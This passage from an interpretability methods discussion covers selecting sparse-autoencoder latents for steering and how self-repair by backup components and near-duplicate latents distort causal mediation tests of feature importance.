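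This is also relevant to SAEGA, which chose its latents by how their activations differed between examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by such statistics does not give the best possible steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. These gains are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement reported in their abstract, where the comparison is with another group's lower baseline.

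If a latent has little effect on the output even when natural text activates it, the test should measure something closer to the latent, such as the later latents that respond to it. If no such measure works, the researcher can't tell whether the optimized text is responsible for the weak effect.

### Backup components

Later parts of a model can also compensate when a researcher disables a feature, so the output changes less than the feature's normal contribution would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer was ablated, another often made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same with single attention heads in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

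When other components compensate for a feature, the mediation test makes it look less important than it is. Suppose that in the invented example the feature contributes 3.0 of the natural text's effect of 4.0, but other components restore 1.8 when the researcher holds the feature at neutral. The effect then falls to 2.8 instead of 1.0, so the feature's measured share is 30 percent instead of 75 percent.

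Comparing the optimized text with natural texts removes the problem only if compensation is similar for both. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation varied greatly from token to token, and that the model sometimes did better after losing a helpful head. A single matched pair of texts could therefore differ because of compensation alone, so the test needs many pairs.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this compensation comes from components that always work against the signal, so removing the signal removes their opposition rather than triggering a reaction. Of the 81 directions that could respond to the neurons they changed, 52 opposed the signal, 16 reinforced it and 13 showed no clear link. The responses were close to linear, so measuring them at a few doses predicted them reasonably well at others. If this holds more widely, researchers could estimate the compensation for a feature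 on natural text and allow for it. So far the evidence comes mainly from true-or-false judgments, with a smaller test on a name-completion task in GPT-2.

Near-duplicate latents can hide a feature's role in much the same way. An SAE may split one concept among several latents with similar directions, so holding one at neutral leaves the others active. Holding the whole group at neutral would test the concept rather than the single latent, and random groups of the same size would serve as the control.
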